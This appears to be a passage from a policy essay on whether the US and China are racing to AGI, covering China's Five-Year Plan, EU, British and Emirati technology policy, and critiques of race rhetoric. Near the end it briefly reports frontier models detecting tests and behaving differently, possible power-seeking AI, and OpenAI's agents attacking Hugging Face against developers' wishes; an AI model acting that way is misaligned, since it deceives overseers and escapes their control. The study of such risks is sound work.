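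China seeks self-reliance in more than computing. Its planners want "basic self-sufficiency in grain" and a domestic foundation for energy, and they made the 2030 targets for grain and energy production binding. The target for research spending, growth of more than 7 per cent a year, is only "anticipatory", meaning that the government expects to meet it but is not bound to. Leaders this worried about depending on imported food and energy would want to make their own chips even without a race to AGI.

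Chinese planners want an "independent, controllable" combination of high-performance AI chips and the basic software to run them. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), published by the congressional commission that had proposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI, reports that officials have been pressing Chinese laboratories to use domestic hardware. Officials have not put the same pressure on how the laboratories train their models, although the commission notes accusations that several rely on large-scale distillation from foreign models. This is only partial self-reliance, since a Chinese model trained on Chinese chips may still have gained much of its capability from an American model. A separate policy on AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, aims for a "secure and reliable supply" and for three to five general-purpose models in deep use across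 the sector.

In quantum technology, the planners want a communication network that links satellites and ground stations, a general-purpose quantum computer that corrects its own errors, and more precise measurement. The network is partly defensive. Two users can exchange encryption keys as particles of light, and an eavesdropper who measures the particles disturbs them, which reveals the eavesdropping. The network would protect some Chinese messages without depending on the mathematical standards that the United States published in 2024. However, it needs special equipment and can't protect a message that someone steals from a computer at either end.

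The biotechnology programme includes gene editing, cell and gene therapies, laboratory-grown organs and faster production of vaccines in an emergency. A smaller item is software for designing biological systems, which China would otherwise have to import. The planners also promise strict regulation of biotechnology research and safer storage of biological data. In the Chinese plan, biotechnology is largely a programme for industry and public health, whereas American commissioners called it a race that the United States must win.

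China's planners intend to draw up a "national list of critical and emerging technologies", the same name Washington has used for its own list since 2020. They also want to strengthen China's advantages in rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and many electronic parts. China dominates the processing of these metals. Beijing is therefore trying to depend less on other countries while keeping them dependent on China. A foreign government could accept the first aim and still reasonably see the second as a threat.

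### Beijing's rejection of the race metaphor

Chinese officials generally avoid describing AI as a race with the United States, at least when speaking to foreigners. The State Council calls AI an "international public good", supports the United Nations as the main forum for governing it, and promises to help poorer countries build their own AI capabilities. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. He proposed a world AI cooperation organization, which the Five-Year Plan also endorses.

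Edemilson Paraná made the argument at more length in Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026). He is an outside contributor, but the magazine is a state-run weekly for foreign readers, so his article is a fair guide to what Beijing is happy for them to hear. He thinks the metaphor hides how much AI depends on scientists, suppliers and open-source software in many countries, and that it helps American companies that want public support and light regulation. His main objection is that talk of a race can start one by drawing the American and Chinese governments into a security dilemma.

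Paraná accepts that AI has become too important to security and economic development for strategic competition to soften. The Five-Year Plan likewise includes both cooperation with all countries and the aim to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". But Beijing rejects the idea of a contest with one winner, and above all the conclusion that the United States should therefore restrict what China can buy.

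That position suits China, which would gain if Washington stopped thinking of chips as weapons in a race. But China may still hold it sincerely, and some of its conduct is consistent with that. The State Council encourages companies and universities to release models and tools openly, and even suggests that students should earn course credit for open-source work. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the race would have good reason to stop its best laboratories from releasing their work.

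### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They limit this conclusion to what China says and does in public, and add that it might start racing if the American story takes hold. They also observe that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

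Chinese policy documents are the easiest evidence to check. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that AI+ does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The article draws on a research paper by its author and colleagues that is critical of the race story, but independent readers of Chinese policy agree. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push*, which treats the Five-Year Plan as a warning to Western governments, finds that Beijing is concentrating on spreading AI through the economy. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, expected a heavy bet on robots and other AI systems, and doubted that such enthusiasm would guarantee success.

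These documents matter in China because they guide budgets and officials' careers. A provincial governor who reads AI+ learns that Beijing will reward him for putting AI into local factories, and he will probably do so. The documents are much weaker evidence about a secret programme, just as Franklin Roosevelt's published economic plans would not have revealed the Manhattan Project.

Transformer has a better argument about chips, which even a secret programme would need. The Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, a step that any serious state-led attempt at AGI would require, according to the article. China's chips are scarce and spread among many companies and local governments. If Beijing were determined to reach AGI first, it could take chips from the weaker companies and give them to the strongest laboratory. That would be hard to hide from the companies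 that lost chips, and it would do China considerable harm in other areas, so the absence of such a move is better evidence of Beijing's intentions than any speech.

But the lack of centralized computing power is evidence only against a race run by the state. The American government has not centralized computing power either, and American companies are plainly trying to build AGI. Beijing's plans could also lead to more concentrated computing power. The Five-Year Plan calls for nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power, and for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" clusters. Such scheduling is mostly meant to match spare capacity with customers, much as a grid operator matches power stations with demand, but officials could also use the system to locate chips if they later decided to collect them.

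Chinese developers also invest much less than their American competitors. Transformer compares Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer that had raised around $2 billion, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. Zhipu is a young company, so Alibaba may be a fairer comparison. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. Even that is far less than the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are putting into data centres. This gap mainly shows that a Chinese company would find it hard to win by the American method of training ever-larger models. Low spending is poor evidence of low ambition when a company cannot buy the chips it wants or earn enough to pay for them.

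The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step toward superintelligence. Such statements help attract engineers and investors, but so do similar statements from Californian companies, and people take those seriously.

The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious idea. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, both think that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. A researcher who holds that view will put money into robots where an American laboratory might put it into a bigger language model. The executives' statements are good evidence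 that some Chinese companies are aiming at AGI in some sense, but they don't show that the Communist Party has adopted the goal.

Chinese models are also only months behind American ones. According to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 top-ranked language models in March 2026. This is evidence of ability but not of a plan to overtake American companies, because a company can stay a few months behind by following the leader closely. For someone worried about dangerous capabilities, China's intentions may matter less than how far behind its companies are, because a Chinese company that aims only to sell office software could still reach a dangerous capability within a year of an American one.

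Military programmes are the largest gap in the evidence. Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence, reports that the Five-Year Plan prioritises the armed forces' transition to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. Outsiders know little about what this involves, and no Chinese developer is likely to reveal the details in court by suing the People's Liberation Army, as Anthropic did when it sued the Pentagon. Drones that pick their own targets could give China a military advantage without any progress towards superintelligence, so the stated programme is better evidence of an arms race than of a race to superintelligence. The secrecy limits how confident anyone can be that China has no military project to build superintelligence, though it is not evidence either way.

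Official interest may also have changed in 2026. In the Five-Year Plan, Beijing encourages work on AI agents and several other methods "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), which examines the plan's 30 references to AI, calls this the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention in 2023 at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership. It finds the wording deliberately cautious, with no deadline or preferred method. A commenter quoted in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum discussion, objects that the Chinese phrase has been in official AI plans since 2017. If so, its return is less significant than the English translation suggests.

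A second reference may be worth watching. Planners want to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", which they list under brain science among methods for treating brain diseases. That placement suggests it is not a bid for world domination, but it does commit the state to building something rather than exploring pathways.

Observers have read the plan's tone in opposite ways. Caixin found it "remarkably subdued" on AI given how well Chinese companies were doing. MIT FutureTech reported that many researchers noticed its confidence, and quoted one who said that five years earlier Chinese policymakers were still mainly trying not to fall too far behind the United States. Both readings could be right, since a government that feels more secure may see less need to use emphatic language.

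Public evidence suggests that the Chinese state is competing hard to spread AI through its economy and end its dependence on foreign suppliers, while some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with far fewer chips than their American rivals. That could change quickly, and the clearest warning would be Beijing gathering scarce chips into one project, telling its best laboratories to stop publishing their models, and restricting what their researchers could say or where they could travel.

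### The European Union's four critical technologies

The European Union approached the subject through economic security, which means protecting an economy from foreign pressure, sabotage, theft and broken supply chains. In October 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, listed ten critical technology areas and asked member states to assess the risks in four of them first: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies.

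The Commission used three criteria. The first was how "enabling and transformative" a technology is, meaning how far it could improve performance across many industries or change them radically. The second was the risk of civil and military fusion, where a foreign government can turn a civilian advance into a weapon. The third was the risk that someone would use it to violate human rights. AI scores highly on all three, since the same methods can run a factory, guide a drone and pick out a protester's face in a crowd. A quantum sensor that finds submarines raises concern mainly under the second.

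The criteria cover how transformative a technology could be and how much harm it could do in the wrong hands, but not whether Europe leads in it or where Europe buys it. The 2023 exercise was therefore mainly about knowledge leaking out of Europe. The list called for joint risk assessments but restricted no sale or investment, because national governments remain responsible for their own security. For example, the decision to refuse ASML a licence to sell a chipmaking machine to China belongs to the Dutch government, not the EU.

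Since then, European officials have worried more about what Europe buys from abroad. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reported to the Commission in September 2024 that the EU relied on foreign countries for over 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Three American companies held most of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider had about 2 per cent.

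In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and the Associated Press later reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had cut off services to the court. Whatever happened, European officials could see that an American president might be able to disrupt a public institution in Europe by pressuring its software supplier. The CLOUD Act of 2018 also allows American authorities with a valid order to require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server in Frankfurt.

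In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission set out to reduce this dependence by building more capacity at home. It wants to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It also proposed up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and a €20 billion fund to help pay for them.

A data centre in Europe protects against only some of the risks of relying on America. European laboratories need not queue behind American customers for computing time, and if a European company also runs the centre, American officials will find it much harder to demand the data inside. But the chips will almost certainly come from Nvidia or another American designer, so the American government could still refuse to license the next shipment. Chips already delivered would mostly keep working, and a stock of them would give Europe a few years to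 find another source. That may be all the independence a public hospital or tax office needs, but a developer trying to stay at the frontier would fall behind much sooner.

Europe also has leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to produce the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. In September 2025 ASML became the largest shareholder in Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known developer of large models. Before cutting off Europe's chips, an American government would have to consider that the Dutch might withhold spare parts from the factories that make them. Mutual dependence can protect a country without the cost of making everything at home, as long as the other side believes the country would retaliate.

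One drawback of requiring hospitals and companies to buy European is that they may adopt AI more slowly, or get less from it, if the European service is weaker. Slow adoption is already one of Europe's problems. The argument for self-reliance is strongest where a sudden cut-off would do serious damage, as in defence, power grids, courts and health records. It seems much weaker for uses such as the chips that run a bakery's advertising software.

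### Britain: what to own and what to borrow

Britain, which left the EU in 2020, chose five critical technologies in its Science and Technology Framework of March 2023: AI, engineering biology, future telecommunications, semiconductors and quantum technologies. Under a law that took effect in 2022, investors must notify the government before they take control of companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, quantum technologies and synthetic biology, and ministers can block the deal.

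British officials have been unusually frank that a medium-sized country cannot do everything. Their 2021 review of foreign and defence policy divided technologies into those Britain should "own", those on which it should "collaborate", and those to which it only needs "access". Owning a technology means leading it from discovery to large-scale production. Collaborating means contributing something that partners value enough to share their own work in return. Access means buying the technology and trying to stay on good terms with the seller.

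Most of British policy on frontier AI falls between collaboration and access. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 said Britain should be an AI maker as well as an AI taker, and recommended increasing public computing capacity for research twentyfold by 2030. The government also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British companies. Yet an American company built the country's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which runs on 5,448 Nvidia chips. Britain has useful control over who uses it and for what, but could not replace it without American help.

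Depending on a close ally is safer than depending on a rival, but an ally will still bargain for its own interests. In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal on AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy, alongside large investments by American companies. Three months later, the United States paused work on the deal over disagreements about other areas of trade. The pause didn't disrupt computing in Britain, but it showed that the American government would use technology as leverage in other negotiations. This is the usual form of the pressure that advocates of self-reliance fear.

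The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, is the best example of a British contribution that others value. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. American companies have given it access to some models before release, partly because it employs people who know how to test them. Britain therefore gets some early warning about models it could not have built.

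On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at a security conference in Munich. The government said "security" better described its focus on serious risks, such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, but the announcement said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

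Critics objected to that exclusion more than to the word. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from its own institute's remit. A model that wrongly flags benefit claims from one ethnic group can ruin many lives even if it is no use to terrorists. Ministers could answer that other regulators deal with discrimination, and that a small group of specialists should concentrate on dangers nobody else can test for. That division is reasonable only if the other regulators have the money and skill to do their part.

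The timing also suggested that Britain was adjusting to Washington. Three days earlier it had joined the United States in declining to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, where JD Vance had dismissed worries about safety. British officials said that the declaration was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, though they may also have wanted to align with Washington.

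Some also feared that a security institute would lose interest in accidents and loss of control, which can happen without an attacker. Its research so far does not support that fear. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million research programme on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. The change of name could still influence which projects ministers notice and fund later. The distinction is also harder to make in Chinese, which uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A British official discussing AI *anquan* with a Chinese counterpart may need to ask whether they are talking about accidents or attacks.

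### The United Arab Emirates as a buyer

The United Arab Emirates has plenty of money and energy but no advanced chip industry. It trains some models of its own, such as Falcon, but relies on American companies for chips and for the most capable systems. It aims to become a customer and host that those companies would not want to lose.

The United Arab Emirates' first concession was to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. G42, its leading AI company, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, and American officials worried that advanced chips or knowledge would reach China through it. G42 began removing the Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that included security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The UAE had hoped to trade freely with both the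 United States and China, but it had to let the United States decide what equipment its main AI company could use.

In May 2025, during a visit by Trump, the United States and the Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirates still needed permission to import the chips, and had to wait until November 2025 for the US Commerce Department to authorize G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The arrangement gives the Emirates far more computing power than it could have produced by insisting on its own chips. But the US government can still influence how fast the campus grows through export licences, and the more the Emirates builds around American technology, the more it would lose if the US stopped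 granting them.

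## The case against treating AI as a race

Many Western researchers, like the Chinese government, reject the race metaphor. In June 2026 Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy published a collection of essays against it, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). Critics make four claims that don't depend on one another: that people who gain from the race story have promoted it, that it makes regulation look like surrender, that it can provoke the race it describes, and that racing would endanger even the country that wins.

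### Who promoted the story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished April 2026 paper he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have used talk of China to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. The evidence in Lu's summary for Transformer is mostly what executives and investors said in advertisements, submissions and hearings, compared with what they wanted from the government.

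American fears of losing to China took hold in 2017, after Beijing published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI sought billions in public money by warning American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting innovation in areas like facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and in January 2025 he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

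Investors used the same argument against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he said he objected because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The campaign is therefore good evidence that investors expected the China argument to help defeat the bill, but weaker evidence that the argument influenced the veto.

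OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its March 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan, and cited China in support of every policy it proposed. It wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright limits on training data. The copyright request has some connection with the rivalry, since a Chinese developer might ignore American authors' rights. But looser limits would protect OpenAI from expensive lawsuits even if China had no AI industry.

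*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of the Senate's AI oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes a related idea, "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies do necessary work for the country's culture, values and interests when they build AI. Altman connected this idea with small businesses, although the most powerful technology companies buy AI start-ups or, if that fails, hire away their founders.

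The race story can be true even if companies profit from telling it. Commercial interest also doesn't explain which policy a government will choose. Anthropic and Nvidia lobbied on opposite sides of chip controls, each arguing that its position would keep America ahead, and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed tightening the controls.

Officials had their own reasons for believing in a race. The news site Axios reported that Biden's senior advisers raised China in every background conversation, and were blunter about it there than in public. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing, finds that state actors and policy commentators largely drive the comparison with the Cold War, because they think dual-use AI is vital to security. But officials are hard to separate from industry. David Sacks had invested in Palantir,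 Meta, Amazon and xAI before he advised Trump on AI, and Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's senior technology appointees, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

The critics also have backers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. It is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and also funds the journalism centre where Lu works. The foundation would presumably welcome an argument for more regulation. But it also gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and funded CSET and RAND, two research centres that Lu thinks helped to shape Biden's chip controls. Lu discloses all this and criticizes several of those groups, so the funding does not obviously explain the article's conclusions.

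Some people profit from the story that the US is racing China to lead in AI, so it is worth checking against the public evidence from China. That evidence supports the critics on superintelligence, but it also shows a government competing hard in chips and in the use of AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a further objection, that the actual race to AGI is among companies, most of them American. If so, those companies would probably keep racing even if Washington stopped talking about China.

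### Regulation as surrender

The race argument can defeat a safety rule even when no one has shown that the rule is bad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. People who hold this belief fear that a rival will dominate unless their own country reaches the frontier first, so they see any rule that slows development as a threat to the nation. Officials drop the rule, their counterparts abroad do the same to keep up, and both countries end up with dangerous systems and fewer safeguards. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters said the country needed it to avoid losing the arms race to China.

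Treating the race with China as a matter of survival can reverse the result of an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety rule would prevent $10 billion of harm, but the delay would raise the chance of losing to China by a tenth of a percentage point. If losing would cost $1 trillion, the delay costs $1 billion and the rule is worth having. If losing would cost $100 trillion, the delay costs $100 billion and the rule looks reckless, though nothing about the rule itself has changed. But if the rule also lowers the chance of an equally costly AI catastrophe by a tenth of a point, its benefits rise to $110 billion and it is worth having again. The appeal to survival therefore defeats regulation only when the analysis includes the risk of losing to China and omits the risk of an AI catastrophe.

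Abiri does not dispute that there is a contest, but he argues that the case for deregulating to win it rests on three assumptions, all of which he rejects.

One argument for racing is that extra speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country would give up permanent safeguards for a temporary advantage. Another argument is that rules seriously hold back innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and cites research on environmental standards, including a review which found that the standards generally had small effects on competitiveness.

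He spends longest on the assumption that a country is safer overall if it races without safeguards. He considers three periods, following a scheme that Amodei presented to the Senate in 2023. In the near term, he expects deregulation to allow cyber attacks and mass-produced misinformation. Later, it would let modestly equipped groups get help with biological weapons, because nobody would be screening DNA orders or testing models for that danger. In the long term, it would remove the means of keeping AGI under human control.

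Abiri's claim about innovation is the easiest to attack. A carmaker may have years to redesign an engine for a new emissions standard, but a frontier developer's lead lasts only months. Some rules are also meant to slow development, such as Amodei's proposed law, which would regulate the pace of frontier work.

How much a rule would reduce the American lead depends on what it slows. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A rule that held back each finished model for two months of tests, while engineers carried on with the next one, would cut the lead in released models to five months and leave it there. A rule that slowed American research by a fifth, with nothing similar in China, would erase the lead in just under three years. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead could accept the testing rule and still oppose the research limit unless China agreed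 to one too.

Abiri also overstates how often talk of a race prevents regulation. The administration that promised to win the race has proposed mandatory DNA screening and imposed new licensing rules on chip exporters. China regulates AI too, and one speaker at the Senate hearings cautioned against adopting its regulations. Any handicap from regulation therefore affects both countries.

### A story that can come true

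Long before the current dispute over chips, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, treated the rhetoric of an AI race as a danger separate from an actual race. They thought a real race might encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or increase the risk of conflict. The rhetoric was already spreading, and they asked what AI researchers could do about it.

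Race rhetoric can do harm by increasing the mistrust behind a security dilemma. Even if no one lies or wants a war, official talk of "global dominance" makes the other side expect a race, and its response then seems to confirm the original fear.

In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead, but it still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built up its own force. The events after Altman's claim about a Chinese AGI project were partly similar. The claim was less influential, but seven years later a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in America. Chinese officials reading that proposal would have had better evidence of American intentions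 than Altman had offered of China's.

Rivals respond to each other's actions and capabilities as well as their words, so rhetoric is only partly to blame. Even if Washington stopped using the word "race," Chinese companies would still be unable to buy the best Nvidia chips. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and China's reactions feed each other. It expects a cornered China to look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

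China's Five-Year Plan shows urgency about chips and caution about general AI, which suggests that export controls have influenced Beijing more than American talk of superintelligence has. If Beijing had been responding to that talk, it would more likely have announced a crash programme to build superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's prophecy had therefore not come true when China adopted the plan in March 2026, though that may have changed since.

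Words still affect how a rival interprets an ambiguous act, such as building a data centre that could run hospital software or design weapons. If American officials describe the whole AI industry as a bid for dominance, a Chinese analyst has reason to assume a military purpose. American behaviour has been mixed, though. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a government fully committed to racing would hardly have let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

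### Dangers to the racer

Even a country that cares only about its own interests may have reason not to race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disagrees with Altman and Amodei, who both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting to AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's later paper with Rendall, published in October 2026, argues that a country that races could lose, set off a war, or lose control of the AI it builds.

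The simplest of these is losing. At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and it may not be the United States. If China is not yet trying, as the three think, an American sprint could push it to compete in earnest. A country that already leads has more to lose from provoking a rival this way.

They argue that a race could lead to war even if neither side wants one. AI is harder to count than missiles, and tests of its abilities are unreliable, so two governments could each expect to win the same war. A secret cyber attack could also leave one side weaker than it knows. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that is losing ground might be tempted to hand nuclear decisions to a machine, for which the Soviet "dead hand" launch system is a precedent. Fear of a sudden shift in power could also tempt a state to attack first. Some analysts doubt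 that even superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, since submarines and mobile launchers can use countermeasures. Rendall and his colleagues answer that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make a government quick to fire. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* gave a similar warning about the aggressive American approach to China in 2025.

Some opponents of racing consider loss of control the worst risk and the least familiar to students of arms races. Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour they want, but many goals can produce the same behaviour, so nobody can be sure which goal the model has acquired. Frontier systems can also often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by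 2043. Racing would leave less time to solve these problems, encourage secrecy and make it harder for Chinese and American researchers to work together.

Some of the race's promoters accept part of this argument. Wang, who bought the newspaper advertisement, and Schmidt, who led NSCAI, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks in 2025. They warned that officials who considered defeat unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, much as some people during the Cold War preferred nuclear war to communism.

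Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the danger of misaligned AI. He argued that America should race so that it would have time for safety work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that he assumed China would not attack first, and would then either accept American terms or be easy to defeat. He also assumed that the American government would care about safety once it was ahead, but they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. He feared a permanent dictatorship in Beijing, but an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator in Washington.

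People who favour racing can reply that a country that stops racing removes only its own contribution to the danger. Suppose two countries each have a 10 per cent chance of building an AI that escapes control and causes a catastrophe, and that the two risks are independent. The combined risk is 19 per cent, and it falls to 10 per cent if one country stops. But if the country that stops is the careful one, with a risk of 2 per cent, and its rival's risk is 15 per cent, the total falls only from about 17 per cent to 15. If the careful country could have used its lead to restrain its rival, stopping would make the world more dangerous, but each country is likely to think it is the careful one.

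The three critics want the United States to avoid provoking a race, seek cooperation on safety, and do safety research even if nobody else joins in. They do not ask it to stop building AI. No country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In the example with two equally risky countries, a published method that halved both risks would lower the total risk from 19 per cent to just under 10, about as much as if one country had given up AI. A government might still hesitate to publish such a method, because a method that makes a model obey its developers also makes it more useful to a rival's army, a problem that applied much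 less to permissive action links.

### Critics who doubt superintelligence

Other opponents of the race think there is no superintelligence to race towards. In a 2025 analysis, the AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vague and grand that it takes priority over everything else. It notes that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI in one agreement as AI that could make $100 billion in profits. It also cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Reagan administration, partly from fear of Japan, spent a billion dollars in the 1980s on an ambitious programme for general advances in AI, but the programme failed by its own standards.

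In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025), who studies military technology at Georgia Tech, puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". His main reason is that machines can predict but cannot judge. War requires people to decide what they value and what they will risk, and he thinks AI does nothing to automate those decisions. He also thinks that utopian hopes and apocalyptic fears both help to sell AI. Defence contractors benefit when officials fear a Chinese victory, and the largest AI companies benefit from safety rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

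These doubts deserve less confidence now than when the critics published them in 2025. A survey about current methods goes out of date quickly, and Amodei now says that AI has begun to speed up its own development, though that does not prove that AGI is near. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that a system can act against its developers' wishes without outperforming people at everything, so someone who doubts superintelligence still has to take loss of control seriously.

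The sceptics also disagree with other opponents of the race about what to say in public. The AI Now Institute complains that warnings of extinction make flawed systems sound all-powerful and strengthen the idea that America must keep them from China. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* adds that such warnings draw attention and regulation away from people AI already harms, including workers and people under surveillance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, by contrast, rest much of their case on the possibility of extinction. Either belief can support restraint, because a race to build superintelligence wastes money if it is impossible and may be deadly if it is possible. The argument for racing, however, depends on AI being powerful enough to change the balance of power but obedient enough for the winner to use.

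Sceptics also object that the race concentrates power in a few companies, a complaint that would stand even if they were wrong about superintelligence. In an earlier paper, the AI Now Institute found that industry and national-security figures had invoked the race to oppose competition law and data-privacy rules, and to win more state support for large AI projects. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that Trump endorsed, and argues that the race story is used to justify such investment while letting companies shape the rules that should bind them.

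The companies can answer that frontier models are so expensive that only a few firms can build them, and that breaking those firms up would help China. The point about cost is fair, but it does not justify every exemption they might want. If a court made a technology company sell a social network, the company would still have its data centres and AI engineers. A privacy law that kept advertisers from tracking people would do little to slow the development of a model that finds flaws in software. An official who is told that a rule would lose the race could ask which project it would delay, and by how many months.

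## Would a lead be decisive, and would it last?

How much a few months' delay matters depends on what the leading country could do with the time. A company seven months ahead of its competitors gets seven months of extra sales. People who believe in a race to a finish line think a country could turn the same seven months into a decisive and permanent strategic advantage. Few of them claim that today's American lead is worth that much, but they argue that a lead would be once AI systems can do most AI research themselves.

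### How a small lead could grow

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Running 10,000 copies would do the work of a million people. Progress would speed up by much less than that, if only because the copies would share a limited number of chips for experiments. But even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. They call this an "intelligence recursion", and they think the first country to achieve it might keep its advantage for years or even indefinitely.

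Suppose an American laboratory is seven months ahead when it automates its research, and from then on it makes progress ten times faster. A Chinese laboratory reaches the same point seven months later and speeds up just as much. It is still seven months behind, but that gap now equals 70 months of progress at the old rate, or almost six years. To make the lead decisive, the Americans would have to use the gap to do something the Chinese could not later undo. If progress slowed again because ideas or chips ran short, the Chinese would catch up.

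Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half thought that, once AI outperformed people at most tasks, technological progress had at least an even chance of becoming more than ten times faster within five years. Rendall and colleagues also see early signs of a feedback loop in the work that coding agents already do for AI companies.

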